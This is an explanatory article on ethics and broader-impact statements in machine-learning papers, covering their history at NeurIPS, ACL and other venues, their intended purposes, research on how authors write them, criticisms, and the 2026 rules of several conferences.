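# Ethics statements in machine-learning papers: what they contain, what they are for, and why many are boilerplate

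## What an ethics statement is and how it entered machine-learning papers

An ethics statement is a labelled passage in a research paper in which the authors discuss the ethics of how they did the work, its possible consequences, or both. It is short and usually appears near the end, under a heading such as "Ethical considerations" or "Broader impact". *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) found a mean length of 169 words at one large conference in 2020. Many of the conferences and journals that publish machine-learning research (venues, for short) now ask for one. A statement about consequences for society is commonly called a broader impact statement, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) calls its version an impact statement.

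### Conduct and consequences

Suppose a paper presents a program that judges from people's social-media posts whether they are depressed. A reader might ask about the conduct of the research, such as whether the people who wrote the posts agreed to the study, how the researchers stored such private material, and what they paid the workers who labelled each post. A reader might also ask about the program's consequences. An employer could run it on job applicants, or it could misread one group's slang far more often than another's. These concerns remain even if the researchers behaved impeccably.

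Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) made the same distinction in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*, written for the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in the field. The first part covers harm to society, with questions about injury to living beings, safety and environmental damage. The second part covers research practice: reproducible methods, personal information in the data, and data that encodes bias against people of a particular race, gender or sexuality.

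Authors often treat both subjects in a single passage, and some venues have told them to. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a scholarly society for research on language processing, published an *Ethics FAQ* for its 2021 conference. The FAQ asked researchers presenting a new dataset to check consent where appropriate, describe how they collected the material and settled on fair pay, and state whether a review board had approved the project. It asked those presenting an application to discuss who benefits if it works as intended, who suffers if it fails, how someone might misuse it, and whether the harm would fall mostly on people who are already vulnerable. It also asked for an estimate of the energy used in work that needs a lot of computing.

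*Ethics consideration sections in natural language processing papers* (Benotti and Blackburn, 2022) reprints a statement from that conference that has both halves. It comes from a paper on dialogue systems that offer people support. The researchers first caution that considerable work is still needed to determine how much support such a system should give. They then report that they told the crowdworkers how they would use the data, paid a reasonable hourly wage and obtained approval from their institution's review board.

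The ethics committee chairs for the 2021 conference of ACL's North American chapter, NAACL, wanted authors to give a clear account of the known facts about energy, pay and privacy, such as what they paid their annotators. For applications, the chairs expected a thoughtful discussion of risks, since no researcher can fully predict what others will do with a published method.

### Where the statement sits in the publishing process

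Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at annual conferences, which review full papers as journals do in other sciences. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) describes a typical timetable. Authors submitted full papers of up to eight content pages by early June. They left their names off so that neither the reviewers nor the area chairs (researchers who each oversee a batch of papers) would know who had written each paper. The organisers could reject some papers without full review (desk rejection), and reviewers assessed the rest. Authors then had a week to read the reviews and respond in one page. Successful authors prepared a final "camera-ready" version by 22 October, and the conference opened on 6 December.

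NeurIPS (2020) explained in its answers to authors' questions that the broader impact section went before the references and did not count toward the eight-page limit. Authors had to include it in both the review and final versions. At ACL 2021, authors who needed the extra space put the ethics section straight after the conclusion.

Authors write an ethics statement after the research is over. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, count this timing among the main differences between the NeurIPS statement and older forms of oversight, which apply while researchers can still change their plans. The timing matters most for how the research was conducted. The NAACL chairs pointed out that if an experiment used data gathered in violation of people's privacy, nothing the authors write in an ethics section can fix that.

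### What an ethics statement is not

Several other documents and procedures overlap with the statement enough to cause confusion. The examples in the table continue the invented paper on depression.

| Item | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics statement | The authors' own discussion of conduct, consequences or both | "An employer could run this program on applicants without their knowledge." |
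| Limitations section | The authors' account of weaknesses in their method or evidence | "We tested the program only on English posts from one website." |
| Approval by an institutional review board (IRB) | Permission from a committee at a university or company for research on human participants | The university's board approves a plan to recruit 200 volunteers. |
| Code of ethics | A venue's standing list of the conduct it expects and the harms it wants authors to consider | "Respect privacy." |
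| Paper checklist | A fixed list of questions that authors answer yes, no or not applicable, with a short justification | "Did you describe the limitations of your work?" Yes, in section 6. |
| Ethics review | An examination of a submitted paper by people whom the venue appoints to judge ethical concerns, usually after a reviewer flags it | Two ethics reviewers ask the authors to strip usernames from the dataset. |

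The same fact can lead to both a limitation and an ethical concern. If researchers test a program only on English posts, that is a limitation of their study. A clinic might then rely on the program for patients who write in Spanish, and this possible consequence belongs in the ethics statement. Benotti and Blackburn end their own paper with a section of each kind.

IRB approval covers only part of research ethics, but some authors offer it as their entire statement. Prunkl and colleagues note that a board looks mainly at direct effects on study participants and much less at what others may later do with the results. Boards can also miss ethical problems in how the research itself is conducted. Bender (2024), a linguist who co-chaired the NAACL committee, observes that the people and communities whom language research affects often do not meet the definition of a "human subject".

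### Precedents

Computing societies and research funders addressed ethics and social impact before ethics statements entered machine-learning papers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computer scientists, has had a code of ethics since 1973. The US National Science Foundation judges grant applications partly on their "broader impacts", although Prunkl and colleagues find that funders tend to word such criteria in ways that invite applicants to list only benefits. They also describe a British experiment that required nanoscience researchers to attach a register of risks to their grant applications. Very few applicants mentioned environmental effects, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about smaller matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, they said they had lacked guidance and felt unqualified for the task.

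Within computer science, networking and security researchers had moved first. Several ACM conferences, including SIGCOMM and IMC, required IRB approval for research involving users or their data and reserved the right to make their own ethical assessment as well. In 2015 SIGCOMM's programme committee had to make such an assessment of a paper on internet censorship. The researchers had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world to test which websites were reachable, without those people's knowledge or consent. After a long debate, the committee published the paper with a note at the top flagging the problem. These checks dealt with the conduct of research, and only for some papers. No large machine-learning conference yet expected every author to write about the consequences of their work.

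### The 2018 proposal

The idea of doing so through peer review came from a group of computing researchers in ACM's Future of Computing Academy. In *It's Time to Do Something*, which first circulated as a blog post in 2018, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) begin by observing that computer scientists' papers and grant applications routinely promise benefits to society and almost never mention harm. They compare this to a medical literature that reports what treatments cure and leaves out the side effects. According to Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age* (2018), several researchers attributed the timing to a combination of worry about advances in AI and the 2016 US election.

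The group proposed that reviewers require every paper and proposal to consider all reasonable broader impacts, both negative and positive. Authors could do this in a section near the end, alongside limitations and future work, and should support their claims with citations. As a lenient first test of "reasonable", the group said authors should address any harm relevant to their paper that has had significant media coverage. For example, the inventor of a new system for online piecework would have to discuss very low pay, and someone proposing a blockchain system would have to discuss its energy use. The group suggested that reviewers in many fields could apply the idea to their next paper to review, without waiting for a rule.

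If a paper's likely net effect was bad, Hecht and colleagues wanted its authors to describe further research or policies that might mitigate the harm. They did not want reviewers to block the paper, even if the authors had no convincing answer. But they wanted reviewers to be very critical of proposals for public grants if the net effect was negative, and they thought a researcher who keeps choosing antisocial projects should find it harder to get a job or a promotion.

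Hecht and colleagues argued that authors can discuss possible harms even though nobody can foresee every use of a technology. Authors already make predictions when they promise benefits, they said, and many harms are not hard to foresee. It was clear years in advance, for example, that driverless cars might disrupt employment. This argument works better for a finished product such as a car than for a theorem about optimisation, and theoretical work has been a problem for every later version of the rule. The group also expected that some authors would not take the duty seriously and would reuse stock text, which they called "boilerplate". They discouraged this but thought it was better than saying nothing.

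### NeurIPS makes it a requirement, 2020

NeurIPS adopted the idea less than two years later. The wording of its new requirement was public by 24 February 2020, when Ofer, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, quoted it there. Authors now had to discuss the wider effects their research might have, both good and bad, including its "ethical aspects and future societal consequences". Unlike the precedents, the requirement applied to every submission, more than 9,000 that year, whether or not the research involved human participants.

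The organisers gave authors little guidance. When answering authors' questions, they pointed to the proposal by Hecht and colleagues, a guide from the Centre for Governance of AI and one paper as a model. Authors whose work was very theoretical, or too general to have a foreseeable application, could write that the discussion did not apply, and about a tenth of accepted papers did so. The organisers also supplied sentences for authors to complete, including one that began "This work has the following potential positive impact in the society". These templates encouraged formulaic prose, though a first-time author with no examples to copy may well have been glad of them.

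NeurIPS told authors that it would not reject a paper solely because of the broader impact section, which reviewers were only to check for adequacy. The 2020 call did allow rejection if the research itself was unethical, for example if its methods or data reinforced unfair bias or its main purpose was to injure. Reviewers could flag such papers, and those with strong technical reviews went to a pool of ethics advisers. The advisers received 13 papers. According to Prunkl and colleagues, four were rejected and seven were accepted on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, by Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, dates the power to reject on ethical grounds to 2021, but the wording of the 2020 call contradicts this.

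### A checklist replaces the section, 2021

The separate section was required for only one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), that year's programme chairs, explained why in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*. They drew on a survey of authors, a workshop on broader impacts and conversations with researchers inside and outside the conference, and concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to write about it. The chairs also wanted to cover more than societal impact, and to get authors thinking about all of these issues while still writing.

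The NeurIPS chairs responded with a list of questions on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact, which they put in the document template so that authors would see it early. "Yes" was generally the better answer, but "no" was not grounds for rejection, and the chairs promised to instruct reviewers to reward candour about limitations and harms. One question was whether the authors had discussed potential negative effects on society, which they could now do anywhere in the paper. Ethics review remained a separate process but now had published guidelines. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that NeurIPS had never before told authors publicly which practices or outcomes it considered ethically relevant.

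A smaller change, to the page limit, may have mattered as much. The 2020 section did not count toward the limit, but in 2021 any discussion of impact did. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the space for societal impact, but a paragraph on misuse still left less room for experiments. Liu and colleagues searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a statement in 768 of them, about a third. In 2020 every accepted paper had included a section, even if it only said that the question did not apply.

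### Other fields follow

Language-processing conferences took up ethics statements at almost the same time, but they started from an existing code of ethics. ACL adopted ACM's code as its own in March 2020. That year's Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) was the first ACL conference to cite the code in its call for papers. Its organisers asked for an explicit discussion only if a paper might raise ethical issues, and they reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. Benotti and Blackburn say NAACL 2021 had the first ethics committee at an ACL conference, but Bender lists two ethics chairs and six committee members at EMNLP 2020.

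NAACL's effort was larger, with 38 ethics reviewers from around the world and written guidance for authors, which ACL reused for its main conference that summer. Both conferences gave authors extra space for an optional ethics section. Benotti and Blackburn found that 90 of the 572 long papers at ACL 2021 included one, as did 141 of 604 a year later. In December 2021, ACL Rolling Review, the society's shared reviewing service, announced a "responsible NLP" (natural language processing) checklist in *Arr Changes December*. The checklist drew largely on the NeurIPS one. NAACL's organisers explained in *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* that authors had to complete it for their papers to appear at NAACL 2022.

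The organisers of the 2022 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) openly adapted the previous year's NeurIPS guidelines. CVPR's *Ethics Guidelines* strongly encouraged authors to discuss consequences in concrete terms. Its *Author Guidelines* mentioned the controversies at other conferences and had separate entries for societal impact and limitations. A second vision conference, ICCV, published similar guidance in 2023. In its *Ethics Guidelines*, the organisers invited authors to think about negative impacts and expected to reject papers on ethical grounds only in exceptional cases.

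*Atomist or Holist?* (Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli, 2022) describes an argument, which sometimes sank to name-calling, between researchers who think scientists should establish facts and leave values to others and researchers who think facts and values cannot be separated. Ethics statements spread despite the dispute. In computer security, where reviewers had been weighing the ethics of experiments for years, the USENIX Security conference eventually made a written discussion of ethics mandatory.

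## What ethics statements are supposed to achieve

NeurIPS introduced its 2020 requirement without explaining exactly what the new section was for. Prunkl and colleagues listed possible aims, such as raising awareness, anticipating impacts, spotting unethical research or getting researchers to take responsibility. They pointed out that nobody could tell whether the requirement was working unless the organisers chose among these aims. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, conceded in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020) that the norms were "not yet well established". He expected them to develop over the next several conferences.

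Organisers and researchers have since offered at least six purposes for ethics statements. These purposes are easy to confuse, but authors would write very different statements depending on which one they cared about.

### Six purposes

One purpose of ethics statements is to make authors think about the effects of their work. Prunkl and colleagues hope that the habit of writing them will eventually produce a generation of researchers who have grappled with these effects and choose projects accordingly. Greene and colleagues treat the writing as a kind of moral education in which authors practice careful observation, imagination and humility about what a new tool can do. If this were the only aim, nobody else would need to read the statement. Notes in a lab notebook would do, and might do better, since people are franker in private. The published text is also poor evidence of how much thinking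 took place, because an author may think hard for a week, conclude that a theorem raises no special concern, and write one sentence.

If an ethics statement is meant to anticipate harm, it has to contain a prediction that other people can use. Prunkl and colleagues think researchers can help because they have a sense of where people might apply a method and know how it fails. They also hope that a warning in the original paper would give regulators more time to respond, since regulation often comes long after a disruptive technology arrives, a lag known as the pacing problem. A useful prediction specifies who might be harmed, by what use of the technology and under what conditions, details that are missing from a statement like "Our method could be misused."

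Somebody then has to act on the prediction. Prunkl and colleagues mention that researchers could look for a technical fix, policymakers could pass rules, and the public could put pressure on companies. Bengio and colleagues likewise wanted the field to consider possible safeguards whenever authors identify a risk. A statement with this purpose needs a proposal and someone to address it to. But Olteanu, Ekstrand and colleagues (2023) point out in *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* that authors who have to supply a remedy for every harm may concentrate on the harms they know how to fix. They suggest that authors think about harms first and remedies only afterwards.

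A statement can also inform people who won't read the rest of the paper. Greene and colleagues describe it as a sort of layman's guide to a new technology. A legislator's assistant, for example, needs plain words, some background and an honest account of how far the system is from real use, though a fellow specialist would find much of this tedious.

Prunkl and colleagues also hope that statements will help a field coordinate, which depends on reading many of them together. If most authors who work on synthetic speech name the same danger, policymakers can take it as a shared view. If they disagree, the field has something to discuss, and experts in law or sociology may find a question worth studying. A common format helps by making statements easier to compare. Even a statement that repeats many others is useful, because it shows that another author shares the concern.

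Finally, organisers may want grounds to refuse a paper. Prunkl and colleagues do not include this among their benefits, but NeurIPS reserved the right in its 2020 call to reject research on ethical grounds. It now states in its Code of Ethics that it does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. To make such decisions, people need to know where the data came from, who consented and what the system is for. But authors will write defensively for these readers. Greene and colleagues report that many data scientists see ethics requirements as a constraint on their intellectual freedom, and they worry that researchers will hide ethical dilemmas for fear of ridicule or punishment. An author who thinks a candid paragraph could get the paper rejected has a good reason to leave it out, which makes the statement less useful for every other purpose.

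Prunkl and colleagues list six risks alongside the benefits. Statements may be uninformative, biased or too speculative to help anyone anticipate harm. If authors play down the dangers, readers may feel falsely secure and end up worse informed than if they had read nothing. Researchers who find the task burdensome or punitive may turn against responsible research in general. The community may polarise along political or institutional lines instead of coordinating. A short section by technical authors may trivialise ethics by giving the impression that anyone can fully work out a technology's social consequences in so little space. People may also draw conclusions from the requirement that its organisers never intended, for example that individual researchers are the best judges of their own work, or that ethics is a formality to complete at the end.

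### Two test papers

Two invented papers show how unevenly the six purposes apply. In one, the authors prove that a common method of optimisation (adjusting a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors) needs fewer steps than previously proved. In the other, the authors release two million photographs of faces for training face-recognition systems. They collected the pictures from a photo-sharing site and labelled them with people's names.

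| Purpose | Proof about optimisation | Face-recognition dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | The authors may finish in a minute, quite reasonably. | The authors may ask for the first time whether the people in the photographs would object. |
| Anticipation | "Training may become cheaper for everyone, including people with bad aims." | "Few photographs show people over 70, so systems trained on them may misidentify older people more often." |
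| Action | The authors have nobody in particular to warn. | The authors can remove the names, restrict downloads and delete pictures on request. |
| Information | A lay reader learns roughly what optimisation is. | A lay reader learns that such collections exist and may include their own face. |
| Coordination | Hundreds of papers could carry the same sentence. | A regulator can compare the collection with others and see which ones lack consent. |
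| Refusal | The organisers have no grounds. | The organisers can ask about consent and refuse the paper if the answer is bad. |

The proof does have some consequences. An engineer might rely on the theorem for a system that violates its assumptions, but this is a limitation, and the authors would normally state it beside the theorem anyway. Faster training might save energy or lead people to train more models, and a mathematician has no special insight into which.

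Every purpose gives the dataset's authors something to write, and the most valuable sentences state dull facts about consent and who is in the pictures. Those sentences could also be the most damaging to the authors. Joe Redmon co-created the object-detection system YOLO and then gave up computer-vision research because of its possible dangers. VentureBeat reported him as saying that virtually no face-recognition research would be published if people took its broader impact seriously.

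### The case for a requirement

The usual reasoning in favour of a requirement seems to need four premises:

1. Research has consequences that somebody could foresee.
2. The authors are well placed to foresee them.
3. Having to write about the consequences makes authors think about them.
4. Thinking at the time of publication can still change something.

If all four are true, a venue can prevent some harm by requiring a few hundred words per paper. The argument is about reflection, anticipation and action, so it gives much less reason to require statements at a venue that mainly wants grounds to refuse papers. That venue could have authors fill in a form about their data instead.

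### Whether anyone can foresee the consequences

For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer science researchers who build applied systems. Eighteen recalled at least one piece of their own work that had unintended effects once people tested or used it. Do and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier scholars that the word "unintended" can excuse people from responsibility for results they could easily have predicted.

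Ethics statements are especially hard to write for general-purpose research. Prunkl and colleagues accept that the later uses of foundational work are notoriously difficult to foresee, even for social scientists who specialise in this, because one technique may end up in a great many applications. Greene and colleagues give the example of the transformer, a neural-network design that first succeeded with language and that researchers now often prefer for images too. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, cite an older version of the problem, Collingridge's dilemma: a technology is easy to change early on, when people cannot yet tell what needs changing, but slow and expensive to change by the time they can.

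Boyarskaya and colleagues reject the claim that general-purpose algorithms are neutral. Developers may build even a generic model with particular applications and people in mind, and it may then work less well for others. Their example is software that judges the sentiment of a text, which developers first made to assess product reviews and others later used to predict suicidal intent. This argument works well for trained models, because their behaviour depends on the data behind them. It has little force for an optimisation proof, which contains no data and favours no particular use. Foreseeability therefore supports requiring ethics statements for datasets, trained models and applications, but gives little reason to require them for pure theory.

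### Whether authors are the right people to ask

Priyanka Nanayakkara, who has studied NeurIPS statements, thinks the requirement implicitly assumes that before anyone else has used a system, its authors know it best. Her co-author Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, reports this view in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), but thinks the assumption misses a big part of the problem. If the consequences are not obvious and require careful thought, she argues, it seems contradictory to expect a good account of them from people who have never considered them. Prunkl and colleagues make a similar point with the reverse case: it might seem inappropriate to ask ethicists to write about whether computers can feasibly carry out some definition of fairness.

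NeurIPS first asked authors for impact statements in 2020. Boyarskaya and colleagues read 35 of that year's accepted papers that were already available as preprints and collected recurring themes from the statements. They describe what they found as "failures of imagination", Arthur C. Clarke's phrase for visions of the future too limited to capture what is coming. Some authors counted only benefits to companies or governments, or looked for harm only in war and mass disaster. Some shifted the responsibility to engineers who might misuse the algorithm. Others treated the section as a sales pitch or set unrelated benefits against the harms. In one paper, the authors wrote that a failure of their method might confuse researchers or engineers but would "not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences".

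Boyarskaya and colleagues also found better examples. Some authors admitted how little they could know about later uses of their work. One pair noted that their method might hurt people who earn money by annotating data on crowdsourcing sites. Boyarskaya and colleagues did not count how often each theme appeared, so their study shows what can go wrong in a statement but not how common it is. It also leaves open whether people who wrote weaker statements lacked imagination or saw no reason to use it.

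Do and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers at ten research universities in North America. Half were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers and half were faculty, and nine worked mainly in AI or related areas. All had experience in industry, and nine had released a system to the public. All 20 said that researchers should consider unintended consequences, but none did so proactively. Ten said they did not spend enough time on the subject, and four said they spent none.

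Do and colleagues found that many participants didn't think considering possible harms was really their job. Some left it to other people, and some trusted their institutional review board (IRB) to catch any problem, although the federal rule that governs American IRBs bars them from considering effects on society at large. Others thought that good intentions made harm unlikely, or that their work was too obscure to matter. One language researcher argued that anyone wanting to produce fake news at scale would probably have chosen a different model.

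Participants also lacked knowledge. A new faculty member felt responsible but "so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it". Nobody reported using any existing brainstorming tools, such as the Envisioning Cards, a deck of prompts about a technology's effects on people. Twenty interviews are too few to establish a rate for the whole field, but people who agree to a half-hour interview on this subject are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so the problem may well be worse across the field.

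Defenders of ethics statements can reply that authors need not do the work alone. In his opening keynote at NeurIPS 2020, Charles Isbell of Georgia Tech wanted machine-learning researchers to stop claiming that such concerns belonged to anthropology or political science and to collaborate far more with outsiders (summarised in Kahn 2020, *A.I. needs to get real*, Fortune). Hullman suggests that authors start with what critics have already published about similar technology and add their own thoughts only where they see a gap.

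Computer scientists also seem to be taking up the subject without much outside help. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, used a trained classifier to find sentences about ethical or social concerns in the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of 101,919 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. Teams made up entirely of computer scientists and engineers wrote 49% of these sentences in 2014 and 71% in 2024. In an average paper by such a team, 7.8% of the sentences expressed such a concern, compared with 20.9% when the team included somebody from the social sciences or humanities. The classifier cannot judge how well a paper handles a concern, so the study is evidence that computer scientists are willing to write about society, but little evidence of how good they are at it.

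Authors are probably the best people to explain how their system fails, but the evidence gives much less reason to think they can work out how a failure would affect people unlike themselves.

### Whether writing makes authors think

Do and colleagues found that their participants anticipated consequences only when required to, for example by a grant application, an IRB form or a conference's ethics statement. Otherwise they reacted after something had gone wrong. This is good evidence for a requirement, because it suggests that many researchers would not think ahead without one. Deborah Raji, then a fellow at New York University's AI Now Institute, made a similar case to VentureBeat in 2020. She said AI research reaches the market so quickly that forcing researchers to take the time would be important in making them more reflective.

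The same interviews also contain the main evidence against this. Participants called the statements "superficial". One saw them as a formality on the way to a publication, and another compared them to a bandage on a deeper wound and doubted that most reviewers took them seriously. Authors usually write the statement last, close to the deadline. Prunkl and colleagues expect that authors who have to choose will improve the paper rather than the statement, especially if the statement hardly affects acceptance. When Ofer posted the NeurIPS wording on LessWrong, one reader predicted trouble from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Authors would then produce the statement for its own sake, although it was meant as a sign of thought.

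Another reader accepted that this would happen but still thought the rule was a small win, because at worst some papers would gain "extra fluff sections", and over time the practice might make concern about safety more normal in the field. That hope is reasonable but hard to check. A commenter on Hullman's post suggested an experiment in which a random half of NeurIPS papers would omit the statement, and researchers would see a year later whether those papers had worse effects on society. A single paper's effects on society would be extremely hard to measure. Researchers could more easily use the same random split to test whether authors who had to write a statement changed anything in their paper, their data release or their next project.

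### What can still change at publication

An ethics statement may prompt even a thoughtful author to consider consequences too late. One of Do and colleagues' participants complained that statements make researchers think about consequences when they write up their studies rather than when they design them. Prunkl and colleagues note that UK Research and Innovation, Britain's public research funder, dropped a separate impact section from its grant applications for a related reason. It wanted applicants to build impact into the project itself.

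Some decisions are still open at that point, though. The researchers who built the face dataset have collected the photographs but have not yet released them. Bengio, Luccioni and Raji (2023), in *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, argue that researchers can often minimise harm through better documentation and more purposeful release of models and datasets, and both usually happen near the end of a project. This stage may also be the last easy opportunity to make changes. Two of Do and colleagues' participants discovered the ill effects of their work only after publication, and found that they could not amend the paper without retracting it or adding a good deal of new research.

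A statement might also influence its authors' later work. Thirteen participants told Do and colleagues that an unintended consequence had affected their later decisions. Three of them abandoned a project or an idea, and three found a new direction for their research. One changed topics after reading Reddit comments about a video of her work. Another participant's demo received more than a million inputs from people trying to make it misbehave. But these researchers had experienced real problems, and writing a paragraph about possible ones probably has much less influence.

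Some critics object that the important decisions belong to whoever deploys the technology. Greene and colleagues illustrate this view with a car, which a driver can use to take a sick person to hospital or to run somebody over. On this view, society should monitor and constrain the uses of a technology, not the research behind it. When colleagues wanted to leave the evaluation to ethics specialists, Raji called this "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher".

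A less moralising reply is that deployers depend on authors for information. A police force that buys a face-recognition system cannot tell who is missing from the training photographs unless the people who collected them wrote it down. The authors should record this even though the deployer may deserve most of the blame for any misuse. Sometimes the authors know from the start who the deployer will be. One participant in Do and colleagues' study had worked on a computer-vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. The participant had come to terms with this because it was part of why the agency was paying for the work.

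### Critics of the 2020 requirement

Roger Grosse, a machine-learning researcher at the Vector Institute in Toronto, complained that the NeurIPS requirement would "lead to trivialization of important issues". According to VentureBeat, he argued that social impact should be left to the researchers who focus on it. He also suggested that the conference's corporate sponsors should have to share statements about their own effects on society. Grosse had a point about the sponsors, whose products reach far more people than most papers do. But a conference could ask both sponsors and authors for statements, and specialists working alone would miss whatever only the authors know.

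Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, objected to the requirement as political. In The Spectator's *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020), he called it "only the latest turn of the ratchet". He argued that machine-learning algorithms are essentially complex formulas with no knowledge of race or gender, and can no more be racist than the equation of a straight line can. In his view, "debiasing" an algorithm means adding a bias in favour of particular groups, which makes it worse at its intended job. He also mocked the idea that every paper on speeding up an algorithm now needed a section on the "social goods and evils of this obscure technical advance". He reported that after he raised questions on Twitter, he received insults and threats, and that a corporate research director published a list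 of people to shun because they had followed him or liked his tweets.

Domingos acknowledges in the same article that both data and data scientists can be biased. This weakens his argument considerably, because the public deals with systems that people have trained on data rather than with bare formulas. Even on his own account of where bias comes from, the face dataset's creators would have something to explain. His complaint about papers that speed up an algorithm is much stronger, and the optimisation proof supports it, although NeurIPS let researchers opt out if their work was very theoretical.

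Greene and colleagues also object to how reviewers act on ethical concerns. For example, a reviewer might reject a paper that presents a method for explaining a language model because the model is biased, even though a method that exposes the bias is working as intended. They also cite Fruit, a chess program whose code became public in 2004. It was much weaker than the best human players, but other programmers improved on its ideas, and its successors are now nearly unbeatable. Greene and colleagues argue that reviewers who demand too much of imperfect work may stop a good idea before it can be developed. These examples support caution about rejecting papers, but they are not reasons to stop asking authors to write about consequences.

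### Papers on responsible AI

Olteanu and colleagues, who work on responsible AI, argue that research in their field, including work on fairness and transparency, needs ethics statements too. In 2023 they found that the field's conferences, including the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, did not explicitly require authors to reflect on adverse impacts, even though the idea had roots in the same community. They think people often assume that such work is inherently beneficial. One participant in a study by Do and colleagues said that research designed to mitigate a problem gave little cause to worry about negative consequences.

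Olteanu and colleagues argue that well-meant work can cause its own kinds of harm. A company can use a fairness framework to make a harmful or absurd technology look legitimate. Researchers who try to make a system fairer may forget to ask whether it works at all, or whether anyone should build it. Some projects pay crowdworkers to label harmful content, which exposes them to it, and researchers who publish this method may also be recommending it to others.

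One proposal is for papers on responsible AI to carry four separate statements. A positionality statement would explain how the researchers' background, experiences and goals shape their approach. An ethical considerations statement would describe the concerns they dealt with during the research. A limitations statement would discuss the limits of their methods, and an adverse impact statement would cover the harm that might follow once other people use the work. In a paper on a content-labelling project, for example, the ethical considerations statement would describe the treatment of the project's own crowdworkers, and the adverse impact statement would describe the risk to future crowdworkers.

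Olteanu and colleagues end with an adverse impact statement about their own proposal. They warn that positionality statements could expose marginalised researchers to prejudice, or accidentally reveal who wrote an anonymous submission. The proposal as a whole might just reproduce the values of the people who already shape the field. So many requirements might also overwhelm researchers and put them off thinking about harm. That danger seems real, given how little time the researchers interviewed by Do and colleagues had found for the subject.

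## What venues ask authors to write in 2026

Each venue sets its own rules on ethics statements. Conferences usually publish theirs months before the event, so many researchers who submitted papers in the second half of 2026 were already following rules for 2027. Of the eight venues in the table below, only ICML requires an ethics statement in every paper. NeurIPS and the ACL conferences require everyone to complete a paper checklist, but a separate ethics section is optional. The other venues either ask for a statement when the work raises an ethical concern or allow one.

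### Who has to write a statement

ICML requires authors to describe the potential broader impact of their work, in nearly the same words NeurIPS used in 2020. The impact statement goes in its own section before the references and does not count toward the eight-page limit. ICML also supplies a ready-made sentence for papers with no consequences that need highlighting. It encourages authors to think before using the sentence, since it will be visible if a reviewer later flags the paper.

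NeurIPS still follows its 2021 approach. Authors need not write a separate section on harm to society, and anything they write about it in the main text counts toward the nine-page limit. They can also use the supplementary material, but NeurIPS describes appendices in its 2026 template as "optional reading" for reviewers. The template includes a 16-question checklist, which goes at the end of the paper and does not count toward the limit. The organisers desk-reject papers without it.

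Authors submit papers to ACL conferences through ACL Rolling Review, which also makes its checklist compulsory and desk-rejects any paper without a limitations section. An ethics section is optional. In its call for papers, ACL Rolling Review allows unlimited extra space for one after the conclusion. In its list of points to check before submission, however, it writes that the discussion may run into a ninth page for a long paper or a fifth for a short one, so a section of less than a page meets both rules.

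For its 2027 conference, ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) recommends an ethics statement of up to one page if authors feel their paper raises questions under its code of ethics. Other authors do not need one. ICLR had the same rule for 2026. Every author must still read the code and acknowledge it when submitting.

For 2027, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) still does not require a statement on ethical considerations and adverse impacts, but it invites authors to add one (ACM FAccT, 2026). It also invites a positionality statement, which authors must leave out of the anonymous version if it might identify them. Limitations belong in the body of the paper. FAccT therefore allows for everything Olteanu and colleagues proposed but does not require most of it.

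*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) requires a broader impact statement only if the work "carries a significant risk of harm". Authors judge whether the risk is significant, at least at first. Of the eight venues, the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) encourages ethics statements the least. Authors may include one, but it counts towards the seven-page limit, which excludes only references. For the final versions of papers in at least one track of the 2026 conference, however, AAAI Press did not count pages containing only acknowledgements, ethics statements or references.

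New Interfaces for Musical Expression (NIME) is a smaller conference for people who build and study new instruments, some of which use machine learning. *NIME Principles & Code of Practice on Ethical Research* (Morreale, Gold and colleagues, 2025) expects authors to list any ethical concerns in a paragraph on the submission site and encourages them to reflect on the same concerns in the paper.

| Venue | Required or optional | Space allowed | Research conduct or consequences | Who reads it | Stated penalty |
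|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | Required in every paper | Outside the 8 pages | Mainly consequences, plus copyrighted data | Reviewers, then the public | Rejection on ethical grounds in extreme cases |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Checklist required, separate section optional | Checklist outside the 9 pages, discussion inside | Both | Reviewers, chairs and ethics reviewers, then the public | Desk rejection for a missing checklist; rejection or loss of publication for violating the code |
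| ICLR 2027 | Optional | Up to 1 page, outside the 9 pages | Both | Reviewers and the public | Rejection for violating the code |
| ACL Rolling Review 2026 | Checklist and limitations section required, ethics section optional | Outside the 8 pages (4 for short papers) | Both | Reviewers and chairs, then the public | Desk rejection for a misleading or incomplete checklist; rejection for neglecting a legitimate concern |
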